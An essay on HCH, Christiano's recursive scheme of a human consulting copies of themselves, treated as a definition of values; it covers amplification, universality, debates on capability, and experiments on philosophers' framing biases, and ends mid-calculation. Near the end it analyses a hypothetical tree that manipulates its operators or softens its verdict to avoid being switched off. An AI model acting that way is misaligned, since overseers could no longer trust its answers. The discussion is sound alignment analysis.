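# Choosing, training and instructing the human at the base of an HCH definition of values

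## What is HCH, and where does a particular human enter the definition?

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy may ask further copies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in 2016 as an exact stand-in for what someone would conclude after thinking a matter through far more thoroughly than any real life allows. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, mostly treat HCH as an ideal that a training method should approach. It can also define values, with "good" meaning whatever such a tree of copies would judge to be good. This definition depends heavily on the one person at the base of the tree, called the template human, or H.

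### Why define values by a deliberation

Nobody knows how to state, completely and exactly, which outcomes a powerful machine should aim for. Polling people is a poor substitute, because their present opinions rest partly on factual mistakes and on never having heard the best argument for the other side. *Indirect decision theory*, a short essay on the website Arbital, supposes that a utility function, a rule giving every possible world a number for how good it is, could probably describe one's preferences, but expects that function to have no simple specification. It therefore defines the function indirectly, taking the utility of a world to be how good the essay's author would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity.

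This approach leaves both the process and the person unspecified. Facts and logic don't settle how much keeping a promise should count against being kind, so a person in the process has to judge. If all careful thinkers would end up agreeing, any of them would do, but nobody has shown that they would, so for now the definition has to name someone.

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012) defined a precise goal for an AI using a mathematical model of a particular human and an idealized computer with no limits on time or memory. The model is the simplest one that fits recordings of that human. The definition places the modelled person at the computer's terminal, free to do anything with it, including simulating colleagues or a pleasant place to live. The number the person eventually outputs is the utility. No physical computer could run the whole calculation, so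 an AI with this goal would have to reason about its probable result. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that a machine could pursue it without obviously terrible results.

The 2012 version relies on one person living through a very long and very strange period. Early readers worried that someone shut in a box for decades with a moral question might become resentful or ill, or drift towards values that the same person would reject today. Christiano later raised a related concern that the person in the calculation ends up very unlike anyone in the real world and might reach conclusions that real people would not. HCH replaces the single long period with a great many short ones.

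### The recursion

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of a piece from January 2016, introduces a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and added that it had plenty of problems. The Arbital text of *Humans consulting HCH* is blunter and has "a pretty problematic model". With H for the person and Q for a question, the definition is one line:

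HCH_H(Q) = H's answer to Q when H may put questions to HCH_H.

The same term stands on both sides, and a reader of the post, Richard Kennaway, asked the obvious question of how the recursion ever bottoms out. If Hugh passes every question along unchanged, no copy does any work. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that some strategies fail and others succeed. Hugh can answer whatever he is able to answer and split anything too complicated into smaller questions. He can also attach a note on how far the splitting has gone, or report back that he made no progress. If Hugh works like this, it is possible to build the tree up from the bottom:

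A_0(Q) = H's answer to Q with no help.

A_n(Q) = H's answer to Q when A_(n−1) answers H's questions.

If every chain of questions starting from Q stops within n steps, then A_n(Q) and HCH_H(Q) are the same. Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* uses chess as an example. To find out whether White wins from a position, Hugh asks the same question about each position one move later, and at checkmate he reports the result. By induction, his answer to the original question is correct, as long as he takes care with positions that can repeat.

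When chains of questions can run in circles, the trouble is worse than wasted effort. The essay writes R[J] for the answers a person gives when an oracle J replies to that person's questions, and it looks for a J such that

J = R[J].

Further reflection would then leave the answers unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such J, provided the answers may be random, but it does not guarantee only one. If some text V disorients readers so much that anyone who receives it replies with V, then an oracle that answers every question with V also satisfies the equation. Christiano thought such an extreme case unlikely, partly because a person can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply to them with V. But when a reader called cousin_it raised the same worry about HCH, Christiano agreed that the choice of H does not determine a unique tree unless the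 questions are well-founded (every chain of them ends), and that excluding the bad solutions would take extra work.

The human, Hugh, enters the definition earlier than one might expect, because whether it has a single answer depends partly on his habits. The formula does not require him to ask smaller questions than the one he received.

### A tree with six copies

Suppose Ines promised her dying brother that she would burn his wartime diaries unread. A historian has now requested them, and someone asks a tree of Hughs what Ines should do.

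| Copy | Sees | Asks | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Ines's situation in full. Should she burn the diaries? | The questions for A and B | Burn them. The promise binds, and the historian's need is too small to release her. |
| A | Does a promise still bind once the person who received it is dead? | The questions for A1 and A2 | Yes, unless living people have a serious need. |
| A1 | Can anything that happens after a death wrong the dead person? | Nothing | I think so. Slandering the dead seems to me to wrong them. |
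| A2 | If survivors felt free to drop promises to the dead, what would people lose? | Nothing | The dying would lose a comfort that costs the living little. |
| B | How much good does one more soldier's private diary do a historian? | The question for B1 | Some, but not much. |
| B1 | What can a historian learn from soldiers' diaries that official records leave out? | Nothing | Daily life, and fear. Large archives of such diaries already exist. |

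Copy A never hears of Ines, because each copy starts from the same state, with no memory of what the others have done, and reads only one message. It then works for a limited time and sends back an answer. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes this as "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question each time. Rafael Harth's introduction, *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, adds the convention that time stops for a copy while the copies below it work, so every reply seems to it to arrive immediately.

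HCH differs from the 2012 version mainly in that it starts the person afresh at every node, instead of starting one person once and letting them change for a very long time. Nobody in HCH has time to change much, but any flaws in the person's starting state are repeated at every node.

Hugh's values clearly entered the verdict on the diaries through A1's reply, which is a bare intuition that no other copy argued for or checked. The top copy's sense that the historian's need was "too small" is another such judgment. The questions that Hugh did not ask are harder to notice. No copy asked whether the diaries name living people whom publication would hurt, or whether the brother might have wanted a historian to have them if he had known that one would ask, though another template might have begun with those questions.

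### What someone has to fix first

In a comment under Christiano's post, Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. He wrote this as HCH_(h,t).

In the definition, h is Hugh at a given moment, in a given room, with given things to hand. The moment matters because Hugh might well answer a question about promises to the dead differently after a bereavement than after a week's rest. *Implementing our considered judgment* fixes both the person and the surroundings, but lets the person write programs, run experiments or consult a friend, whose opinions presumably then count as part of the set-up too. The copies are also limited by what Hugh knows and can find out. However many there are, they cannot give the exact weight of Mars if Hugh does not know enough to work it out and cannot collect the data in the time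 allowed. Christiano did not consider this much of a drawback when a machine consults the tree about what to do, because the tree can reply that the machine should run an experiment.

The time t matters because of what a person can do with help. The essay allows a few days and concedes that a few seconds would not give reasonable judgments, since there would be no time to take in an answer to a question like "How should I approach this?" Short working times do not mean little total work. Cousin_it proposed a tree in which each person has one day and ten questions, with ten levels in all. That comes to

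1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 copies,

or about three million years of labour, in which nobody works past the first day. Cousin_it wanted to know the hardest problem such a tree could solve. Christiano's reply began with the words "Depends on the human", and how capable that human must be is a large question of its own.

Bandwidth, the amount of information one copy may see at once, also varies. The essay lets each question and each answer be a file of up to one gigabyte, which is more text than anyone could read in a few days, but a copy might instead see only a sentence or two. A Hugh limited to single sentences has to judge someone's life from other Hughs' summaries instead of reading the whole story himself. The channels between copies vary too. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes weak HCH, the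 tree described so far, from strong HCH, in which copies can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. Each copy in strong HCH still starts fresh, but it can build on work that other copies have saved in the shared memory.

The remaining setting is the human's preparation, which neither h nor t shows explicitly. A Hugh who has spent two years practising how to split questions is a different h in the formula. So is a Hugh who has memorized a manual of instructions on how every copy should split, answer, refuse or pass on questions. The manual could instead be sent as text with each question, but then it would use up bandwidth and reading time. A fixed procedure that several people carry out together could also serve as h.

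In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That proposal states the desired properties without giving a construction, whereas HCH gives a construction and leaves its defenders to argue that the properties follow. Their argument depends on H, and Shimi notes that Christiano treats H as a black box with guarantees such as "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable". Shimi suggests that making those words exact may be just as hard as formalizing human values, which the indirect definition was supposed to avoid. This seems right, but it is not fatal to HCH. People often pick out reasonable individuals without a formal theory of reasonableness, and HCH needs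 only the individual, though it cannot supply a proof that they picked well.

### The definition and the training method

Once the settings are fixed and circular questions are ruled out, HCH_H(Q) has a definite value, whether or not anyone can ever compute it. Amplification, by contrast, is a procedure people can carry out. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented it as a way to train AI systems on problems too hard for a human to judge directly, by building the training signal out of solutions to easier subproblems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives the simplest form, in which Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

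A first model learns to imitate H alone. A second learns to imitate H assisted by the first model, so it imitates a tree of depth two, as Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Each further round adds a level. If every imitation were perfect, the models would reproduce A_0, A_1, A_2 and so on, and HCH would be the limit of that series.

Real imitations of HCH are imperfect. Each model has to answer in far less time than the system it copies, and according to Harth's guide it can be expected to lose a little competence at every such step. An unlimited HCH tree can play perfect chess by searching every line of play, which no trained model can do. The choice of training questions can also cause failures. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a scheme in which a predictor answers 99% of questions alone and learns from the person's actual work on the other 1%. If those training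 questions are random strings, nearly all of them are garbage, and a predictor could get 99.999% of them right while failing on every question that makes sense. Christiano's fix was to train on the kinds of questions that arise while answering other questions. Zhu also warns against taking the picture too literally, because on his account no agent produced by the full training process thinks like a tree of humans.

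A bad answer from a trained system can therefore have two different causes. The model may have failed to imitate the tree, which is an engineering problem. Or it may have succeeded, and the tree built on this H would give the same answer. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues address the first cause, but only for algorithmic tasks. Better training of the model cannot fix the second, because a perfect imitation of a tree built on a badly chosen H would reproduce its bad answers.

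In the post, Christiano recognized that HCH depends on the human. He hoped that buildable versions of HCH would be as capable as the prediction or learning methods inside them and would stay aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise." He also saw a tension between these two hopes, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He suggested HCH itself as the standard for alignment. If Hugh is rash, the tree will be rash too, and a system that copied it faithfully would count as aligned by that standard. No step in the recursion checks for prudence or wisdom, so someone outside the tree has to judge whether Hugh has them before he answers the first question.

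## How capable must the template human be, and can the tree make up what is missing?

One of the first readers to comment on Christiano's 2012 proposal worried that the person in the calculation would need a minimum level of intelligence. "A village fool would fail," the reader wrote, and asked why anyone should believe that a reasonably intelligent person would not. The worry is more pressing for HCH. The person in the 2012 version had unlimited time and could have spent the first century learning mathematics, whereas each Hugh gets a day or two before the next Hugh starts again from the beginning.

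The template human must have some minimum ability, since a tree of chimpanzees would never prove a theorem however many levels it had. Computers also have a minimum, and it is surprisingly low: any machine that can carry out a small set of basic operations can, with enough time and memory, run every program that any other computer can run. A home computer from the 1980s could do a modern computer's calculations if it had enough time and floppy disks. If reasoning has a similar threshold and ordinary people are above it, a slower Hugh only needs more copies of himself, which HCH can supply without limit.

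### What it would mean to be above the threshold

Christiano calls this property universality. His *Towards formalizing universality* is about whether large enough teams of humans can carry out reasoning of any complexity, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding. His definition compares a question-answering system A, such as an HCH tree, with an arbitrary computation C, such as a chess program. Because a program's beliefs aren't explicit, he allows any reasonable way of ascribing them. For example, if a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number were composite, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime.

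The comparison needs a judge. Write E for the judge's own expectations, and E_A and E_C for the beliefs of the system and the computation. A dominates C, in the judge's eyes, if for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

Whatever the judge learns about what A and C believe, the judge's estimate of X matches what the judge expects A's estimate to be. If the judge learns that A estimates X at about 10 and C at about 50, the judge will also estimate X at about 10. The system is universal if it dominates every computation in this way, ideally while using only slightly more resources than that computation.

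A tree might be able to match a method that none of its copies could have invented. Christiano's example is a program that searches by trial and error for a set of axioms, finds one that predicts past data well, and deduces new predictions from it. A tree that can see the same data can check that the axioms make the data probable, infer by Bayes' rule that the axioms are probably true, and then follow the deductions line by line. No copy has to be clever enough to think of the axioms. This is an argument that such cases are manageable, but it falls well short of a proof that HCH is universal for any actual human. Christiano presented the whole definition as preliminary.

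The definition also requires a universal system to know every fact the judge knows, which is awkward for anyone choosing a template. Christiano's example is that a debate Paul arbitrates may be universal from Paul's point of view, but a debate Alice arbitrates cannot be unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows. The threshold for Hugh therefore depends partly on what he knows or can find out. If he has never heard of a relevant fact and cannot find it out, anyone who knows it has a reason to distrust his tree, however brilliant he is. Christiano hoped for a better definition that did not depend on the judge in this way, but he did not have one.

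Some knowledge is also out of reach for copies of the person who each work only briefly. In a 2016 post on amplification, Christiano imagined a brain that stores a random rule assigning 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The rule can be consulted only by reading the person a string at one bit per second. If each copy lives for N seconds, no number of copies can find the value for a string of N + 1 bits. He called this kind of barrier an obstruction, meaning a division of all possible policies into a lower and an upper group such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one at the level of the upper group.

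Losing random bits doesn't matter, but Christiano recognized that the stored information might concern what the person values, and that a day might be too short to bring it out. He did not think this mattered much, because a machine that understood only the basics (people want nothing terrible to happen, and want to stay in control) could behave acceptably and learn the rest later. This is a good defence of an assistant, but it doesn't work for a definition of "good", which is fixed from the start. If Hugh would reach a settled view about promises to the dead only after living with the question for a month, a tree of Hughs who each have one day contains at best some guesses about what that view would be.

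### Ten levels of people with one day each

Christiano gave his one concrete estimate of what a tree could do when he replied to cousin_it about the ten-level tree, with its three million years of labour in one-day pieces. He said it depended on the human, but guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if copies may use pointers, which are references to stored material that a copy can pass on without reading it all. He added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree, but got no answer.

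The tree supplies three million years of labour, but nobody in it has time to understand the whole problem. Of its 1,111,111,111 copies, 1,000,000,000 are at the bottom level, so 90% of the labour comes from people with one day and nobody to ask. The person at the top, who has to write the final answer, has one day to make sense of ten replies. Einstein spent about eight years on general relativity, which is far less than the tree's total but far more than any one copy gets, and he knew calculus before he started.

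In the 2016 post, Christiano considered nearly the same task, which was to have people who each have one day and have never learned calculus write a good textbook on general relativity. He wrote that perhaps no copy could learn the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many copies who somehow still produce correct sentences about it. "This sounds like a hard problem," he wrote. In later discussion he said he was hopeful because people can divide up anything they can state formally. One copy can work with one constraint on a theory and another copy with the next. On this account, a scientist's intuition is mainly a faster way to reach what formal reasoning would also reach. Another participant was unconvinced, and imagined a scientist who spends a week digesting everything so far and is then replaced by another who has to spend a week doing the same.

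Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) has the fullest statement of the sceptical case, with Christiano's replies included in the text. Yudkowsky supposed a starting person who is smart, knows only concrete arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra in the one day allowed. He asked how copies of this person would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because, as far as he could see, no everyday metaphor conveys it well enough for an engineer to use. The copies could operate a program that does the inventing, but he compared that role to "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". He was also not sure that a tree of people with an IQ of 90 would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

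Christiano answered that someone should run the experiment on tasks simple enough for existing methods, once he and Yudkowsky had agreed on what would count as hard. He also conceded that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. Richard Kennaway had similarly objected, in a comment on the HCH post, that the machine only gives Hugh the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. So there is a limit to what the tree can do, and the disagreement is about how high that limit is. Christiano believed that people, even people with little time each, eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. Yudkowsky compared them to a Go-playing network that improves somewhat when it runs for longer and then stops improving, with no outside score to show whether its latest opinion is better than the last. In actual Go, the winner of a finished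 game provides that score, but an answer about promises to the dead has no comparable outcome.

Yudkowsky's further objection is more serious for a definition of values. Good people who operate parts of a machine they don't understand can't make the machine good, because they can't tell what it is doing. In the tree about Ines's diaries, Hugh's values shaped the verdict because copy A1 understood a question about wronging the dead and answered it. A tree in which each copy applied one formal rule to one line might still prove theorems. But if it produced a verdict about what is good, Hugh would not have judged anything along the way. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and rested his case on building the tree without the kinds of search that cause trouble. That addresses the fear that the tree will do harm, but it doesn't show that the verdict is in any real sense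 Hugh's. For value questions, then, the template must be able to understand the important subquestions, not just follow instructions.

### Guarded and bold templates

A tree's capability depends on Hugh's willingness to take risks as well as his raw ability. Suppose the Hughs need an argument that none of them can think of. A bold Hugh can order a search through billions of candidate arguments and keep whichever one convinces the copies who read it. Christiano accepted that brute force can replace creative insight in this way, but also that a powerful search may turn up something that attacks the evaluators, such as a text that convinces people for reasons unrelated to its truth. Yudkowsky expected this to happen if something much smarter than the copies were trying to win their approval. A guarded Hugh refuses to run a search whose results he can't check, which makes his tree safer but leaves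 it unable to answer some questions.

Christiano saw this as a tension between capability and faithfulness to the human, and said the question was whether a prudent human can have both. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he doubts that a tree would be universal if the people in it had to respond to arbitrary complicated inputs, because some inputs would probably make them behave badly. He would therefore restrict each person to a range of inputs small enough to handle reasonably throughout, yet rich enough for the tree as a whole to reason about anything. Nobody has exhibited a range that meets both conditions. The restriction would also keep people from using some of what they know, because some knowledge comes out only in response to a long document or a complicated situation.

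How much capability one should give up depends on what the tree is for. Christiano had good reason to worry about falling behind, because an AI system has to compete with systems built by less careful people, but a definition of "good" has no competitors. If a tree of guarded Hughs replies that it can't tell whether Ines should burn the diaries, the definition has a tolerable gap. It would be worse if a bold Hugh at one node fell for a persuasive text, because the tree might then confidently give a false answer. This seems a reason to choose a more cautious person to define values than to train a product, though a Hugh who declined every hard question would define very little.

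### The giant unstated list

Caution helps only if Hugh knows what to be cautious about. In 2021 two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Joe Collman, argued about this in the comments under Wentworth's post *The Plan*. Wentworth thought that much of the optimism about HCH came from a mistake about why bureaucracies fail. In his experience, most people in organizations already meant well, so giving every job to the same well-meaning person would not fix the failures. He thought bureaucracies fail because bosses can't write instructions that cover every unusual case, good ways of splitting up a new problem are scarce, and it is hard to judge answers to specialist questions without some background in the specialism.

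Collman replied that for a capable, well-calibrated and cautious H, the bureaucracy argument mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient, and nobody had designed it for efficiency. A tree could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness, with many parallel teams trying different approaches and criticizing one another, as scientists do. He saw no strong reason to expect such a tree to give a wrong answer rather than admit its limits and offer some useful suggestions, though he didn't insist that it could solve every problem. He thought the argument applied better to amplification, where so much checking might take too many resources.

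Wentworth answered that some failures can't be fixed with any amount of extra labour. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, he can ask somebody to help him, but he probably lacks the background to judge who would be good at helping, and he would have the same trouble choosing someone to help with that choice. If the top copy words the question badly, the copies below can't repair it, because only the top copy knows what it meant to ask. Wentworth was also tired of hearing that the humans can "just do X" whenever anyone raised a problem. Enough of these replies add up to a "giant unstated list of things the humans need to do", and he wanted to see the whole list in advance. Hugh couldn't solve this by first asking other copies which questions to ask, because those copies would need to know which questions to ask about that, and Wentworth could not see how this regress would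 ever produce a complete list.

The list did not trouble Collman. "Of course" it exists, he wrote, and "that's why we're putting H into the system"; anyone who could write down every requirement probably wouldn't need a human. He would have the top copy forward a hard question unaltered to a community of copies, with pointers back to the original context and standing requests to report any ambiguity. He also assumed that H would be a hand-picked team with well-chosen tools. Since somebody had found a remedy for each problem so far, he was "pretty confident" that this team would find one at least as good, given a couple of weeks and access to their own HCH. He wanted more certainty than this, but thought it was impossible when relying on a human at all.

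Wentworth thought this was close to the main point of disagreement. He argued that watching a scheme work gives no useful evidence about whether it asks the right questions, unless the observer already knows what those are. So a team that can't work out beforehand how to avoid such failures should not expect to work it out with HCH either. He granted that the same argument applies to people's own reasoning, but there they have no alternative. He therefore made an exception for a simulated long reflection, in which the people themselves think for a very long time, because it does as well as they would have done anyway. Such a reflection resembles what Christiano proposed in 2012 and later moved away from.

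Wentworth's premise is right and important. No one can certify a tree by reading its answers, because an answer that overlooks a consideration looks the same as one that overlooks nothing. But his conclusion goes further than the premise supports. People do sometimes discover that they have been asking the wrong question, usually because two lines of work that should agree turn out to disagree. A tree can produce enormous numbers of these disagreements, and each one is a signal even to someone who doesn't yet know the right answer. Wentworth's argument still holds fully for any blind spot that all the Hughs share, because no two copies would ever disagree about it.

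Collman shows that the complete list is too much to demand, since nobody produces one before appointing a judge or a surgeon. His positive claim is weaker. Researchers found the remedies so far with years to think and critics to prompt them, so their record is little evidence of what a team would find in two weeks with only itself to consult. He had also replaced Hugh with several of the best people he could think of, which amounts to conceding that the threshold is high. What remains of his case depends on the team being "hand-picked", and so on somebody's ability to recognize the right people when the questions are about values. Wentworth's worry about telling experts from prestigious fakes applies to that choice as well.

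### Are moral philosophers better templates?

Professional ethicists are the obvious candidates for questions of value, since they have read the arguments and thought about the cases. At a minimum, their judgments should not depend on irrelevant details of presentation. This matters in HCH because each copy sees only the wording that another copy chose, with the considerations in whatever order that copy listed them.

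Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this hope on philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Their best-known cases come from the trolley problem. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a side-track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a person into the boxcar's path, which kills that person. People who saw Push first tended to disapprove of it and then rate Switch lower to match, while people who saw Switch first more often approved of it and then condemned Push. The order changed how many respondents rated the two acts as morally equivalent, and the effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

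The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end, the experimenters asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters also arranged a second pair of cases to push answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among respondents with a philosophy PhD and a competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suggests that many philosophers judged the cases first, under the influence of the order, and then picked a principle to fit.

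Critics soon raised doubts. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that people who answer as they go may learn something from the first case, which would be rational. Regina Rini found it odd that philosophers would show the effect at all. Peter Singer, for example, would not need to work out whether we must save a drowning child, because he has been giving the same answer for decades. Rini suggested that the philosophers who shifted might not have had settled views on these cases, so the results would not count against colleagues who do.

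Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) took up several of these points in a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They also added Drop, a variant of Push in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, and asked participants whether they had held stable opinions on the trolley problem beforehand. The table gives the share of each group who rated the paired cases as equivalent.

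| Experiment and group | Cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, non-academics | Push and Switch | 53% | 68% |
| 2012, academics outside philosophy | Push and Switch | 55% | 71% |
| 2012, philosophers | Push and Switch | 54% | 73% |
| 2012, philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | Push and Switch | 50% | 75% |
| 2015, all participants | Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
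| 2015, all participants | Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| 2015, professors specializing in ethics | Push or Drop, and Switch | 26% | 56% |
| 2015, all other philosophers | Push or Drop, and Switch | 42% | 52% |

Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long (a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49). They also drew more distinctions between the cases, but the order of the cases swayed them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or stable opinions about them, did no better than the rest. The ethics specialists look worse in the table, but the difference was not statistically significant.

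The same participants chose between two responses to a disaster, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers took the gamble. When equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would be saved, 32% and 43% did. The wording affected answers to the second case much less than answers to the first. This counts against defending the answers by reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because on that reading the wording should have affected both cases equally.

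One result did not replicate in 2015, when the order of the cases made no clear difference to philosophers' views on double effect, which 59% endorsed after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. This weakens the answer to Horne and Livengood, because Schwitzgebel had relied partly on the question about the doctrine coming after everyone had seen all the cases. But it does not clearly refute that answer, since only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original experiment and had not already heard of the earlier research. Rini was also unpersuaded by the question about stable opinions, arguing that few professionals will call their own views unstable unless they are given some assurance that this is nothing to be ashamed of.

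Later work by other researchers is slightly more favourable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, describes a preregistered experiment that tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by luring it towards himself, past a fisherman whom it will then kill. The question mentioned either the swimmers' rescue or the fisherman's death, and this difference significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. The disaster wording affected both groups. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so. In the discussion under the article, one of the researchers acknowledged that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Horvath and Wiegmann also found no sign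 of a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported in philosophers, whose judgments had seemed to depend on whether they or somebody else acted in a scenario.

So expertise in ethics does little or nothing to protect people's judgments about these puzzles from the effects of order and wording. Ethicists might still make good templates, because the participants spent only a minute or two alone on each case, while a Hugh has a day and can ask for help. Philosophers may also be better at other parts of the job. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. A philosopher at the top of the tree might therefore divide up the question about the diaries more sensibly than Hugh did. But the experiments give no reason to think that the same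 philosopher in A1's place, asked for a bare intuition about wronging the dead, would give a steadier answer than anyone else.

### Can tests find people with good judgment?

Tests can identify some relevant abilities. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short sums with a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) *One Way To Do Philosophy*, an online essay, cites a 2010 study by Livengood and colleagues in which people with philosophical training scored up to three times better than people without it, in a sample of 4,000. A high score suggests that someone checks their first impressions. The 2015 trolley experiment did not include this test, so it doesn't show whether the philosophers who would have scored highest were also the ones whose judgments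 stayed steady.

Tests of knowledge look less promising as a guide to judgment. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, developed a validated test of expert knowledge about the free will debate. They found that extraversion, a partly heritable personality trait, still predicted verified experts' judgments. A template human chosen with such a test would be well informed, but their temperament would still influence their answers.

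Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback may reduce bias more than reflection or instruction does. Forecasters, for example, get feedback when events eventually show whose predictions were good. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell have proposed using experiments to find good judges for AI debates, which is easiest on questions with known answers. A person's record on such questions is surely worth having, since a template who misjudges evidence about soldiers' diaries will misjudge the historian's need for them. But we can't tell from that record whether the person gives a promise the right weight.

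One can test whether a person's judgments are stable without knowing the right answers, and stability matters more in a tree than in a single conversation. Schwitzgebel estimates that presentation order shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 percentage points in the cases he and Cushman tried, so most people may be unaffected. But he also points out that a 20% chance of instability is worrying when a conclusion depends on several judgments in a row. If a verdict needs five independent judgments, each with a 20% chance of changing with the presentation, the chance that all five hold steady is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

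Psychologists have trouble measuring order effects in one individual, because someone who has seen Push before Switch can't then see them fresh in the other order. Any Hugh who thinks of it can avoid this problem by sending the same question to two copies of himself, with the considerations reversed for one of them, and checking whether their answers agree. If they disagree, the judgment is unstable, and the Hugh who asked still has to decide which answer to use, or whether to report that Hugh has no settled view. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies that make the same mistake in either order will also agree.

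## How much of one person's character ends up in the values defined?

If people could find a template human whose goals they share, a tree made of copies of that person would seem to have no reason to work against anyone, because every copy would start with those goals. A philosophy PhD student argued this in a 2022 paper about HCH. The student reasoned that a model that learns how someone answers questions also learns how that person answers questions about value. With a carefully chosen exemplar (the paper's word for the template human), we could then be sure that the tree shares his goals and ours, and that it would not deliberately mislead us if he would not.

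Joe Collman, who had defended HCH against Wentworth, disagreed. He first objected that copying might preserve Hugh's values but not his goals, because goals depend on what a person can do. Someone who would never do a certain thing today might do it after receiving a trillion dollars, and having a billion copies of himself is a much larger gain for Hugh. Shared values make it unlikely that the tree would manipulate people for the sake of it, but they don't rule out manipulation as a means. For example, the tree might conclude that the people consulting it are moral monsters and that there is too little time to change their minds honestly.

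Collman also thought "sure" was too strong even for values, about which one could be somewhat confident at best. He expected the tree's values to differ from ours, since anyone we might select has values that differ from ours in some respects. Better selection can reduce this difference but can't remove it unless the person selected agrees with everybody.

If the tree defines what is good, the first objection implies that a verdict can be correct by definition even though no copy of Hugh believes it. Collman imagined a person who knows that the output "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. Asked for the capital of France, this person will reply "42", and so will a faithful tree of copies. An answer is an action, and a decent person chooses actions partly for their effects. Suppose Hugh believes that animal suffering matters far more than most people think, but expects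 the operators to switch the machine off if its verdict sounds too strange. He might return a milder verdict than the one he believes, and that verdict would then define what is good.

The student replied that a meek research assistant would be enough, one that works on whatever people ask, including the wrong questions. Collman answered that the reason to trust the tree was that it imitates a human. A meek tree would have to stop imitating the human wherever the human would not be meek, and he had seen no argument that it would still be trustworthy in those cases. This seems right. Hugh's willingness to bend an answer for a good cause is part of his character, and it affects every verdict the tree returns.

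### Why more copies don't correct the template

People ask for several opinions because different people make different mistakes. Suppose a question has a right answer and seven judges each get it wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority errs only if at least four of them do, which has probability

Σ C(7,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ (for k from 4 to 7) ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.3%.

Seven copies of Hugh do much worse, even if Hugh is exactly as reliable as each of those judges. Say that 5 of his 10 percentage points of error come from a shared blind spot, so that on 5% of questions every copy is wrong. On the other 95%, each copy errs independently at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If M(n) is the chance that most of n independent judges err at that rate, the majority of n copies errs with probability

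0.05 + 0.95 × M(n).

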